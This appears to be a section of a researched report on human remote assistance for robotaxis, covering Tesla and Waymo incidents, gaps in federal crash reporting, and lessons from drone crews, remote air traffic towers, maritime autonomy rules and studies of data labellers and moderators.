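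All three cars hit things that weren't moving, so delayed video is an unlikely explanation by itself. At 9 mph a car travels 1.2 metres in 300 milliseconds, and a fence across the street should be visible from much farther away. The remote drivers may have had a poor view of objects close to the car or low on the ground. They also couldn't feel the kerb or the slope as someone in the car would, a problem that the Las Vegas study of remote driving had identified. But Tesla's narratives are only a few sentences long and don't describe what the remote drivers could see or whether the ADS tried to stop the cars.

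The speed limit probably kept the damage small, but a car that mounts a kerb could hit a pedestrian, and being hit at 8 mph can injure someone badly. Electrek contrasts Tesla's remote driving with Waymo's 2 mph tool for moving stuck cars. Waymo's caution is sensible, but the Houston car was also doing 2 mph, and a low speed doesn't help much when neither the worker nor the software has noticed an obstacle.

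Electrek also observes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is inevitably true because interventions that went well don't generate crash reports. The three crashes are about one in seven of the 22 that Tesla had reported by then. Neither figure gives the failure rate, which depends on how many times Tesla's staff had driven cars remotely, a number Tesla has not published. Three crashes would be one in every 100 attempts if staff had done so 300 times, or one in 10,000 if they had done so 30,000 times.

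### The San Francisco power cut

Remote staff can also fail by answering too late. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also send a request for a person to confirm that its choice is the safest. Many cars sent requests at about the same time, which created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer with their hazard lights flashing.

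*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figure must count stoppages, not cars, because Waymo told California's utilities commission that only 829 of its vehicles had operated in the area, an average of about two stoppages per car.

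If every stoppage had lasted only the minimum two minutes, the cars would have been stationary for a total of 53 hours. The true total is probably much higher, but at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 Waymo declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic. The company has instead emphasized that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the stoppages. That is an achievement, but if most of the stoppages happened at dark signals, there was roughly one long stoppage for every four or five successful crossings.

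SFCTA reports that at least three of the stalled cars directly hindered the emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars were in firefighters' way at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Pat Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told the hearing that a Waymo had entered an area it should have avoided and that a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's first responders handled at least two of those.

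The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders. City officials complained that Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case. Helping a firefighter blocked by a robotaxi is far more urgent than confirming a car's decision at a dark junction, so an overload of routine requests should not be able to delay the hotline. Waymo hasn't said whether the same people were handling hotline calls and requests from cars.

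The backlog is hard to explain by the average workload alone. Waymo's filing to the utilities commission covered 11 hours. If all 7,000 crossings happened in that time and each required a confirmation, assistants would have received about 640 requests an hour. Seventy assistants taking 30 seconds per request could have handled 8,400 an hour. Waymo may have had fewer people on duty in December, and some of them were helping cars in other cities. More likely, requests came in bursts, as the queueing model would suggest, and a person needed far more than 30 seconds to judge a gridlocked junction in the dark. Some cars may also have sent repeated requests while they were stuck. Waymo could settle the question by publishing the number of requests and the waiting time for every ten minutes of that day.

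Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests another reason in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has noticed that automated-driving companies have poor systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when there are too many to answer. Some of Waymo's cars were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free one particular car before the others could move. A system that treats each request separately can't do this, and the delays can then become far longer than a shortage of staff would cause. Smith was speculating, and wrote most of the post before Waymo had given its explanation. But Waymo later told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems, which suggests that its earlier arrangements were inadequate.

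Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. It now gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Chinmay Jain, a product manager at Waymo, told the hearing that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo says it introduced these confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. The company also gave the staff who answer its emergency hotline more training. It would not tell the hearing when it would have more people to respond, or how many remote staff it has relative to the size of its fleet.

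This was a practical solution to the backlog, but it removed a human check. Whether that made the cars less safe depends on how often the check had changed what a car did. If assistants almost always confirmed the car's plan, the requests were causing traffic jams for very little benefit. If they sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of another vehicle, the change replaced visible stoppages with a smaller, less visible risk of collisions. Waymo must have this data in its logs but has not published it.

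Missy Cummings, an engineer who used to advise the federal road safety regulator, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure that there are backup staff for catastrophic failures. For dark traffic lights, Waymo's approach is probably better, because no company will pay hundreds of people to wait for the next power cut. Cummings's proposal makes more sense for emergencies that nobody has prepared the software for. In the same article, Koopman calls the power cut "just a shot across the bow" compared with an earthquake, which could also bring down the mobile networks that the cars need to reach anyone.

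Smith makes a more basic objection, that a car that waits for help in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't stop, is arguably a Level 3 system, which relies on a person to take over, rather than the Level 4 system Waymo says it is. SAE defines a minimal risk condition loosely enough to include stopping in the lane, so Waymo can reasonably say that it met the definition. Smith has spent four years asking SAE to set a minimum standard for where a vehicle may stop. Events in San Francisco showed why one is necessary. One car stopping in a lane may be tolerable, but hundreds did it there and blocked an ambulance.

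### After the collision in Santa Monica

Remote staff can be useful after a crash even when they could have done nothing to prevent it. On 23 January 2026, eleven days after the Austin case, a Waymo with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but still struck her. She fell, then walked to the side of the road with minor injuries.

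After the car hit the girl in Santa Monica, a remote assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb, north of the collision, where it stayed until the police arrived. The ADS could not talk to an emergency dispatcher or judge when to clear the lane. Moving a car after it has hit someone is dangerous if the worker doesn't know where the person is. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. The girl in Santa Monica had walked to the east kerb, where a northbound car would normally pull over, so the assistant had to be sure she was out of the way.

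The NTSB has not yet said how soon the assistant called, how the assistant learned of the collision or what the cameras showed. The case is therefore evidence that remote staff can do this work, but not that they always do it quickly.

The collision also bears on Waymo's argument, in its recall filing, that a car's sensors could still detect and avoid people while it was illegally passing a school bus. In Santa Monica the sensors were working and the car braked, but the child appeared from behind a vehicle too late for the car to stop. The law makes drivers wait for a school bus even when they can't see any children in the road because a child can appear this suddenly. When the Austin assistant answered "No", the car's sensors therefore still gave children some protection, but only a limited amount.

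### What the federal crash data leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under a standing order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A company must also report a crash between other parties if its vehicle contributed or allegedly contributed to the impact.

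A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leads to a vehicle being towed. It must report other crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. By then it must also report some crashes with less damage, such as those in which no other vehicle was involved. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later.

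The order therefore produces prompt information about collisions, including minor ones. It misses most of what can go wrong with remote assistance, because a bad answer from a remote assistant usually leads to a traffic violation, a blocked lane or nothing at all.

| Event | Reportable as a crash? | Where the remote worker's part came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school bus, January 2026 | No, because nothing was hit | NTSB's preliminary account |
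| San Francisco stoppages, December 2025 | No, unless a stopped car contributed to a collision | Waymo's own account and the city hearing |
| Tesla's fence and barricade crashes | Yes | Narratives that Tesla kept confidential until May 2026 |
| Tesla's tree stump crash, May 2026 | Yes | Narrative, and the field for the type of driver |
| Santa Monica collision, January 2026 | Yes, within five days | NTSB's preliminary account |

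The order also has a gap for remote driving. A company must report a crash only if the ADS was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before it, or if someone tried to engage it. The rule may not cover a crash that happens after a remote driver has switched the ADS off and driven for a minute. At 10 mph, a car travels about 130 metres in 30 seconds. Tesla uses remote drivers for work such as recovering a car from a dead end or a building site, which could easily take longer than that. Tesla's three reports may therefore not include every crash that happened under remote driving, though there is no evidence that any are missing.

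The data also make it hard to find the cases in which remote staff took part. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines "Remote", in the field for type of driver or operator, as anyone outside the vehicle who can drive it remotely, take over after a failure or provide assistance. A company could therefore enter the same code for a person who steered a car into a fence and a person who answered a question about traffic cones. Electrek treats the code in the Houston report as Tesla's admission that somebody was driving the car remotely. The report's narrative makes remote driving very likely, but the code alone doesn't establish it.

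Companies also use the field inconsistently. Tesla first entered "Remote" for the Houston crash, so searching that field would find only one of its three remote-driving crashes. The other two can be identified only from the narratives, which companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Tesla did so for all of its crashes until May 2026. As a result, for ten months after the fence crash, the public could see that a Tesla had hit something but not that someone had been driving it remotely.

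NHTSA warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified, that one crash may appear in several reports, and that the totals are not adjusted for how far each company drives. Adjusting for miles would help compare driving safety, but measuring the accuracy of remote staff requires the number of requests they answered or the number of times they took control. Companies don't have to report either number.

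The number of errors is just as hard to establish, because discovery depends largely on chance. In the Austin case, cameras on the school bus recorded drivers who passed it illegally, the school district collected the evidence, and federal investigators were already interested in Waymo and buses. If an assistant tells a car that the left lane is closed when it is really the right, a camera will rarely record the mistake, and other drivers will see only a robotaxi behaving oddly. Correct answers leave no public trace either, so officials would not hear of an assistant who noticed a stop arm that the software had missed and kept the car still.

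The known cases can't establish how often remote assistants make mistakes, because nobody knows what share of mistakes comes to light. For a rough estimate, suppose Waymo's 70 assistants spend a tenth of their time on requests that take 30 seconds each. They would answer about 7.4 million requests a year. They would give about 7,400 wrong answers a year if they got one in a thousand wrong, and about seven if they got one in a million wrong. A public record with one or two confirmed mistakes is consistent with either rate.

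## Records from military drones, remote air traffic control and ships

Other fields have put people in charge of distant machines for longer than robotaxi companies have, or license those people more strictly. The US Air Force has flown drones for about 30 years. Remote control towers, where air traffic controllers watch an airport on screens instead of through a window, opened in the 2010s. Shipping adopted an international code for remotely operated vessels only in 2026, so it has detailed rules but almost no record of how well they work.

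### Drone accidents and what counts as human error

The Air Force knows how many hours its drones fly, so it can calculate their mishap rate. *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013) gives lifetime rates of 7.58 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for the MQ-1 Predator and 4.58 for the larger MQ-9 Reaper. Robotaxi companies have not published the equivalent for remote assistance, which would be the number of wrong answers per 100,000 requests.

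In the five years to September 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predator drones per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 U-2 spy planes and 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008, *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*). Remote piloting may not explain the whole gap, because the Predator was a new design and the other two had been in service for decades.

Both studies sorted causes with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which builds on psychologist James Reason's idea that accidents happen when failures at several levels line up. Investigators start with what the crew did wrong, such as a slip or a bad decision. They then look for conditions that made the error likely, such as tiredness or a confusing display, then for failures by supervisors, and finally for faults in how the organisation buys equipment or sets procedures. Tvaryanas and Thompson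 applied the system to 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005, to see whether the same chains of failure recurred. Taranto applied it to 88 Predator and Reaper mishaps from 2006 to 2011, all involving human error.

Under this system, a bad purchasing decision and a slip of the hand both count as human factors, so a high share of "human error" is weak evidence about the operators. Taranto cites past analyses that found human error was a causal factor in 80% to 90% of aviation mishaps. But equipment failures cause most of the US Army's drone mishaps, according to the Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*. Both can be true because one accident can have several causal factors. If an engine fails and the crew then handles the failure badly, one analyst may count a human factor and another may classify the accident as an equipment failure.

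A design fault contributed to the crash of a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006, but the NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the pilot's error. When the pilot's console froze, the pilot moved control to the neighbouring console, which the camera operator had been using. A lever that had adjusted the camera's iris now controlled the engine's fuel, and its position shut the fuel off, stopping the engine. The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the pilot's failure to use the checklist, which required matching the levers before the switch. It also cited the absence of an instructor who should have been there. The NTSB listed the console's repeated, unfixed freezes and the agency's weak supervision of the programme only as contributing factors.

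The finding was fair, since the pilot did skip the step. But an operator's action is the last event before an accident and the easiest to establish, because the equipment records it. The decision to give one lever two jobs may have left no trace in the accident data, and retraining the pilot would not have changed the lever. The same could happen in the Austin school bus case if investigators looked no further than the assistant's "No".

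Taranto examined whether the aircraft or the control station had more influence on human error. The Predator and the Reaper fly differently, but crews controlled both from the same kind of ground station. If the aircraft had more influence, the two should have produced different patterns of error. Of 20 subcategories of cause, only organisational climate helped to predict which of the two aircraft had crashed or been damaged, and Taranto found no statistically significant difference between them in human error overall. He suggested tying requirements for human performance to the station instead of the aircraft.

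This is weak evidence for the station's role in the errors. Eighty-eight mishaps are too few to rule out a real difference, and the crews shared an employer and much of their training, which could also have made their errors alike. The coding also involved judgement, and when two other specialists checked it, their agreement with the original investigators was moderate to good. Still, a regulator who approves a robotaxi without examining the remote worker's screen could be overlooking an important part of the system.

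### Why the Air Force ran short of crews

Air Force drones have a crew of two, a pilot who flies the aircraft and a sensor operator who runs its cameras. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the number of drone pilots required had risen by 76% since fiscal year 2013. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) reports that the Air Force had had fewer drone crew than it was authorised to employ since fiscal year 2016, despite offering bonuses to those who stayed.

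Air Force drone crews had been working in a constant surge since 2007. They flew combat missions from bases in the United States, so the usual policy on rest between deployments didn't cover them. In January 2017 the Air Force approved a policy under which a unit would either fight or train at any given time. It planned to apply the policy fully by fiscal year 2024, but in 2020 GAO found that the Air Force had no overall measure of whether it was recruiting and keeping enough people to do so.

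GAO also reported that shift work and the intensity of operations were straining crews, and that the Air Force was trying to reduce burnout. Some of its evidence came from focus groups at three bases, whose views may not represent the whole force. GAO examined staffing and quality of life, not whether tired crews made more mistakes, so its report can't show how long remote assistants can safely work.

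The shortage affected training more directly. The Air Force had calculated how many instructors it needed from a 2009 course of 49 training days, but the course had since grown by about 70%, to 83 days, so the estimate was too low. The Air Force hadn't filled even that many posts, and officials temporarily shortened the training to cope.

A robotaxi company that expands quickly could come under the same pressure. Motional's figure of 60 days of training, for example, applies to one point in time, and a company short of staff has a reason to shorten such a course. GAO could detect the problem at the Air Force because it had access to staffing records and could interview instructors and students, whereas Senator Markey had only the companies' letters.

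### A controller's licence and one airport at a time

An air traffic controller in the European Union needs both a licence and an endorsement for the unit where they work. After initial training and a medical examination, they train at that unit to earn the endorsement. They keep it only by continuing to work there and passing further assessments. A controller who moves to another airport has to qualify again there, however experienced they are.

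These requirements still apply when controllers work from a distant screen. In 2019 EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, revised its guidance on remote towers and its material on controller licensing together. The guidance now fills 97 pages in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Guidance Material on Remote Aerodrome Air Traffic Services* (2026) and covers matters such as the traffic circuit, the airport's surroundings and the local weather. The licensing regulation is law, but guidance of this kind is not binding, as EASA explains in a presentation.

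Requiring an endorsement for each airport becomes difficult when one centre serves many. Remote tower centres increasingly use the same staff for several airports, according to *Using flexible controller validation methods to advance the endorsement practices* (2025), a survey by the Italian company Deep Blue and the German Aerospace Center. Suppose a centre serves ten airports and each controller holds endorsements for three. On a shift of ten controllers, only three on average could handle traffic at any given airport. The rule protects local knowledge but removes much of the staffing flexibility that makes a large centre attractive.

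According to IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, remote towers began in single mode, in which a controller manages one airport at a time, typically a quiet one. The worldwide rules on air traffic management refer to EASA's guidance on single mode. Air traffic companies are now considering having each controller serve several airports at once (IFATCA, 2025), a practice the federation has opposed since 2014.

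The difficulty is real, although IFATCA represents controllers whose jobs such a change could threaten. Pilots at two airports may call at the same moment, and one airport may be in fog while the other is in sunshine. A centre therefore needs rules for deciding which airport comes first and for passing one to a colleague when the workload is too high. A robotaxi company needs similar rules for a surge of requests. However, its ratio of vehicles to staff isn't comparable with the number of airports per controller, because a controller watches traffic continuously, unlike a remote assistant.

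Remote towers have an encouraging record of use. EASA's presentation describes several years of operation, with remote towers serving as an airport's main service and as a backup, and two new airports that opened with remote service. But this record does not provide a measured accident rate, and small airports would take a very long time to produce one. If a remote tower handled 10,000 flights a year for ten years without an accident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 33,000 flights. Near-miss reports would accumulate much faster.

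The question of foreign staff also came up with remote towers, well before Waymo disclosed its centres in the Philippines. In *Human dimension in remote tower operations* (2017), the European expert group EGHD pointed out the need for clear agreements on staff's responsibilities and liabilities when the tower and the airport are in different countries.

### A master for every ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument for ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). An IMO committee is due to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan how governments will gather experience with the code, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). IMO expects to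 adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) sets a high standard for remote operators, who should be qualified at least to the level required by STCW, the 1978 convention on the training and certification of seafarers. They should also train in remote operation, demonstrate that they can do it, and become familiar with the particular ship and operations centre. IMO sets no minimum number of hours for the additional training. It lets governments accept experience in a remote centre as equivalent to time at sea when an operator renews a certificate. This is practical, but operators could eventually go many years without being on a ship.

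Britain is trying out a more detailed scheme. The *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework*, from the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, offers a common route to certification. Candidates can prove the competences in its table through approved courses, simulators, practical training or examinations. The training record book also includes a master's statement that the candidate is suitable.

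IMO's code differs most from practice in robotaxi companies in how it assigns responsibility. Under the code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, even when software is steering, and who has the means to intervene. The master may work from a centre on shore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at any moment. A new master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

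The IMO also comes close to requiring all five elements of oversight. It says operators should be able to interpret what the system is doing, verify its decisions and override it, with "ample time and sufficient information" to take control. A robotaxi company could not meet that standard with remote assistants who see a vehicle only when it sends them a question.

IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator. A centre that runs several ships should have a separate staffing document for each, and every government involved should have approved its plan for sharing the work. Staffing should allow for fatigue and emergencies. If a government approved a centre's operators to control one ship, adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval. Each ship can have only one master at a time, but the code does not explicitly stop one person from being master of several ships.

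An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. This is a sensible precaution against events like San Francisco's power cut.

Difficult questions remain about centres located outside the country where a ship is registered, which were on the agenda in IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. IMO's safety committee left remote operators' labour and social conditions to the International Labour Organization, according to a draft paper published by the Council of the EU. Few ships yet sail without a crew, so the code is evidence of what maritime regulators think competence requires, but not of what has kept ships safe.

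### What carries over to a robotaxi's request

| | Air Force drones | Remote towers in the EU | Ships under IMO's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Pilots are mostly officers with aviation expertise; sensor operators are enlisted | Licensed controllers with a medical certificate | Qualified at least to the seafarers' standard |
| Training | 83-day course, as of 2020 | Initial training, then training at the unit | Training in remote operation; no minimum hours |
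| Local knowledge | Training for the unit's missions | Endorsement for each airport | Familiarisation with each ship and centre |
| Workload | Crew of two | One airport at a time in single mode; several at once is disputed | Staffing document for each ship, approved by its government |
| Investigation | The Air Force's own investigators; GAO audits staffing | National accident investigators | Logs available to governments and marine investigators |

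The people in the table stay with a machine or a place long enough that they can come to understand what is happening. A remote assistant may get a question about an unfamiliar street and finish with it in 30 seconds, so a ship-style handover would be impractical. If every request began with a five-minute briefing, one assistant could answer about 11 an hour instead of 120, and the vehicles would block the road while they waited. The assistant's screen has to show the necessary context instead, for instance by replaying the seconds before the vehicle stopped.

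The long professional training doesn't carry over either, at least to questions about cones and lane closures. A person doesn't need anything like a ship's officer's certificate to see whether a school bus has its stop arms out. But Tesla's remote drivers control a moving machine through a console, as drone pilots do, so the lessons of the Nogales crash about controls and checklists apply to them directly.

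An air traffic controller needs an endorsement for the specific tower where they work, and a similar rule could be useful for remote assistants. Waymo certifies its assistants by type of request. Companies could also require assistants to qualify for each city by passing a test on its school bus laws, unusual signals and common road closures. Vehicles would then wait longer for help, because small city teams respond more slowly than one large pool. Letting each person qualify for several cities would shorten the added wait, and a company could limit the rule to questions whose answers depend on local law.

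IMO's approach to growth would be easier to apply to robotaxis. A company could be required to resubmit its staffing plan to an outside body whenever it added a city or greatly enlarged its fleet. The plan would have to cover what happens if many vehicles send requests at once. The reviewer would not need to set one staffing ratio for every company.

Access to logs matters even more for cars than for ships, because a remote assistant's wrong answer may cause no damage and go unnoticed for weeks. The IMO's 30-day storage minimum would be too short for many such cases. Investigators would also need a record of what was on the assistant's screen, not just the answer. Without it, they would have little chance of determining whether the assistant was careless or the question was badly worded.

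A fleet could also have the equivalent of a ship's master, such as a duty manager with the power to call in more staff, withdraw a faulty prompt or take vehicles off the road. The remote assistant should not have this role, because an assistant lacks a master's authority and time to understand the situation.

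## Field studies of content moderators, data labellers and remote robot operators

A remote assistant who spends 30 seconds on a request from one car and then gets another from a different car works more like a content moderator or a data labeller than a ship's master. Content moderators decide whether posts may stay on an online platform. Data labellers, also known as annotators, mark up images, video and text so that software can learn from them, and some correct the software's mistakes while it is in use. Many of them work for contractors, often in a different country from the company that uses their answers. Some contractors have let researchers sit beside their staff and watch. The resulting studies describe how people behave when a manager times and scores their judgement, a subject the robotaxi companies' letters leave out.

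### Correcting a shop's software from India

In *Making Data Work Count* (2023), Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues studied two annotation centres in smaller Indian cities and towns. One researcher spent 160 hours there between June and August 2022, watching annotators at their desks and talking to 30 of them and to 15 team leaders and managers. The annotators were typically recent graduates in their twenties.

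One team of nearly 100 people did a job very like remote assistance. They supported shops without tills, mostly in richer countries, where customers pick up what they want and leave, and software works out the bill using data from cameras and shelf sensors. When the software couldn't identify a shopper or reliably determine what was in a basket, an annotator in India watched the video and made the decision in near real time.

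The client decided each week how many people it wanted on each shift, based on how many shoppers it expected. It usually wanted the most people from 10 pm to 7 am, when North Americans were shopping. Annotators had six days off a month, which might not be consecutive. Waymo's Philippine staff probably work similar hours if they cover the American day, because noon in San Francisco is 3 or 4 am in Manila.

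Managers judged the team on average handling time, one of the two measures Waymo uses to score its assistants. The centre produced a daily report comparing each annotator and each type of task with a baseline agreed with the client, using green for times that met the baseline and red for those that didn't. To set a baseline, the centre timed its staff on about an hour of new work and asked the client to approve the result. On a mapping project, the staff found 50 tasks an hour realistic, but the client pressed for 60 or 70. A senior manager complained that people cannot sustain their first-hour pace for days.

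The contractor could not easily refuse because it hoped to win more work from the same clients. Waymo's vendors may have more say over handling times, or Waymo may set generous ones, but neither Waymo nor its vendors have published how they agree on them.

Handling times also did not reflect the help that annotators gave each other. They often turned their screens towards a neighbour to ask whether a shopper was taking an apple or putting it back, or which brand of fizzy drink was in a blurry picture. Some of the products were unfamiliar in India. Once, an adult came into a shop with three children, who ran about picking things up while the adult put many of the items back. Three or four annotators worked on the bill, each following a different person through the video, and then agreed on the total. The centre's records could list only one annotator per answer.

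A remote assistant who can't tell whether a school bus has its lights on might also do well to ask a colleague nearby. Interiano says that Aurora limits irrelevant conversation where its remote staff work. This rule is sensible as long as staff don't think it forbids asking for a second opinion.

### How scoring discourages dissent

Senior annotators at the Indian centres checked other people's work, and whenever they changed an answer, the centre recorded an error against the person who had given it. The records had no category for items without a clear answer. Clients regularly sent new instructions and priorities, so annotators had to keep up with changes in what counted as correct.

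The centre gave each annotator a single score from 1 to 4, based on their accuracy rate, productivity and "goodwill". Goodwill covered helping colleagues, but also compliance and how often someone asked for time off.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues observed an annotator who couldn't work out whether a product was a film or a video game. She asked her colleagues, who weren't sure either. One advised her to skip the task, because if their accuracy fell they would have to sit through a meeting and a lecture. The client therefore lost an answer on the kind of item that was difficult for its software. The study can't show how often this happened, but everyone with an accuracy score had the same incentive to skip difficult items.

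Someone who thinks the expected answer is wrong has an incentive to give it anyway. Let *q* be the chance that the worker is right to disagree, and *u* the chance that a reviewer would recognise this. If the reviewer otherwise sides with the expected answer, a dissenting answer counts as correct with probability *qu*, and the expected answer counts as correct with probability 1 − *qu*. Dissent is therefore the safer choice only if

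*qu* > 1/2.

A worker who is 80% sure of an objection, and whose reviewers would recognise 60% of justified objections, has a 48% chance of making a justified objection that reviewers recognise (*qu* = 0.48). The worker therefore protects their score by giving an answer they believe is wrong. Reviewing only a sample of answers doesn't change this, because it reduces the risk of objecting and the risk of conforming equally.

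The problem is worse when one mistake is far more dangerous than another. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that a school bus still has its signals on. The assistant should keep the car waiting, because the delay is trivial compared with the possible harm. But if all errors are scored alike, that caution would count as a mistake 19 times out of 20. In its letter, Waymo says it measures "correctness" but doesn't explain whether some errors count for more.

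Waymo has a big advantage over a labelling company because its cars keep recording after they get an answer, so it can often see what happened next. If an assistant said the left lane was closed, for example, a reviewer could check whether the video then shows cars using it. Waymo could score assistants on this evidence instead of on whether a supervisor would have given the same answer.

Waymo's staff may also be able to skip difficult questions. They can log out for a break whenever they are tired, and the system reassigns their work. This protects well against fatigue, but it could also let someone avoid a request that might lead to them losing their certificate. Handing a question to someone else is often right if that person is better able to answer it, so a company should record these cases without punishing the staff involved.

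Reviewing a small sample of answers is a poor way to find out who is making mistakes. If an assistant answers 2,000 requests a month and gets one in 100 wrong, a reviewer who checks 40 answers at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding none of the 20 mistakes. Waymo's team leaders hold monthly coaching sessions and use sampled events to find gaps in knowledge, but the company doesn't say how many events they sample.

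*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends mixing "gold" tasks, which have known answers but look like ordinary tasks, into annotators' work, and suggests giving some items to several people. Gold tasks are especially useful for rare errors because a manager can include as many difficult cases as the test needs. But they work only if the official answer is right. If the scene is ambiguous, a gold task may measure workers' agreement with the client more than their ability to see what is happening.

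The Indian team's own audits put its accuracy at 99.5%. That may be true, but it measures agreement with the centre's own checkers, and the centre had a commercial reason to want a high figure. The centre, not the client, paid for the checks, and it used the results to ask for more staff. Even a true accuracy of 99.5% would be worrying in remote assistance. If Waymo's assistants answered 7.4 million requests a year at that accuracy, they would get 37,000 wrong.

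### Speed, strain and accuracy

The evidence that this kind of work can harm people is much stronger than the evidence that the harm makes their answers worse. A team leader at one of the Indian centres said annotators who fell behind in the morning made more errors in the afternoon as they rushed to meet the day's target. His impression deserves some weight because he watched the hourly figures closely, but the researchers didn't measure the effect.

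In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked an AI system's suggestions for ten tables and corrected them where necessary. Time on the whole task had almost no correlation with accuracy, and people spent an average of 55 seconds whether their answer was right or wrong. But when the analysis controlled for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, people who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer corrections. Average accuracy fell to 21% on one table. A manager who looked only at handling time would have missed this, because time is a weak guide to whether someone has understood the problem.

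Most of the evidence on health comes from content moderators. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines who worked for contractors of a large technology company. They also studied 45 workers in the United States who moderated content, labelled data or gave technical support. About 26% of the moderators in each group had symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% had symptoms suggesting depression.

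In the American group, clinicians' interviews confirmed that the moderators had much more severe symptoms of PTSD than the labellers and support staff, and were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. That ratio is unreliable because the group was so small. But the comparison suggests that most of these figures shouldn't be applied to remote assistants, who look at cones and parked vans far more often than at violence and in this respect are more like the labellers and support staff.

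Some remote robot operators see distressing things. Waymo's Event Response Team deals with collisions, so its work could include watching video of someone getting hurt. Waymo's wellness programme for its remote assistants assesses mental health and cognitive overload, but Waymo hasn't published any results.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that moderators who thought their employer cared little about wellbeing were more likely to be depressed, which may apply more widely. They concluded that the organisation of the work mattered as well as the amount of disturbing material. This is plausible, though someone who is depressed may take a bleaker view of their employer. The survey also reached only people still in the job, so it could have missed those who had suffered most.

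*Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, 2022) has the same problem. The experiment tested whether positive emotional stimulation would reduce stress among more than 300 experienced moderators, who judged 200 invented posts. Moderators who had done the work for longer had a more negative experience, which probably offset most of the benefit of the stimulation. If the worst-affected moderators had already quit, the true effect of long service is probably larger than it appears in the experiment.

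Protecting workers can also slow them down. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested a tool that softened the wording of hateful posts before moderators read them. Moderators took longer with the tool and their measured fatigue didn't change, although their comments suggested the idea could help their wellbeing. If a company introduced such a tool without relaxing its handling-time targets, its staff might be no better off.

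The link between strain and wrong answers has not been established. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that stressful working conditions could change the judgements of people whose preferences between chatbots' answers are used to train the software, and so affect what it learns. But it acknowledges that direct evidence on these raters is limited and that most of what researchers know about strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. The argument is reasonable, but it is still a hypothesis for chatbot raters, and even more so for remote assistants.

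### Operating Tokyo's shop robots from Manila

Some remote workers in the Philippines control machines directly. Astro Robotics in Manila employs people to look after robots that restock shelves in Tokyo. The Japanese company Telexistence makes the robots. According to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023), the two companies wanted Filipinos to be able to do physical work in Japan without moving there.

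The best account of remote robot operators' work is a 2025 report by the news site Rest of World. According to the extract published by Human Progress, Telexistence had put robots in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores, and staff in Manila monitored them around the clock. When a robot dropped a can, a worker would put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to help it pick the can up.

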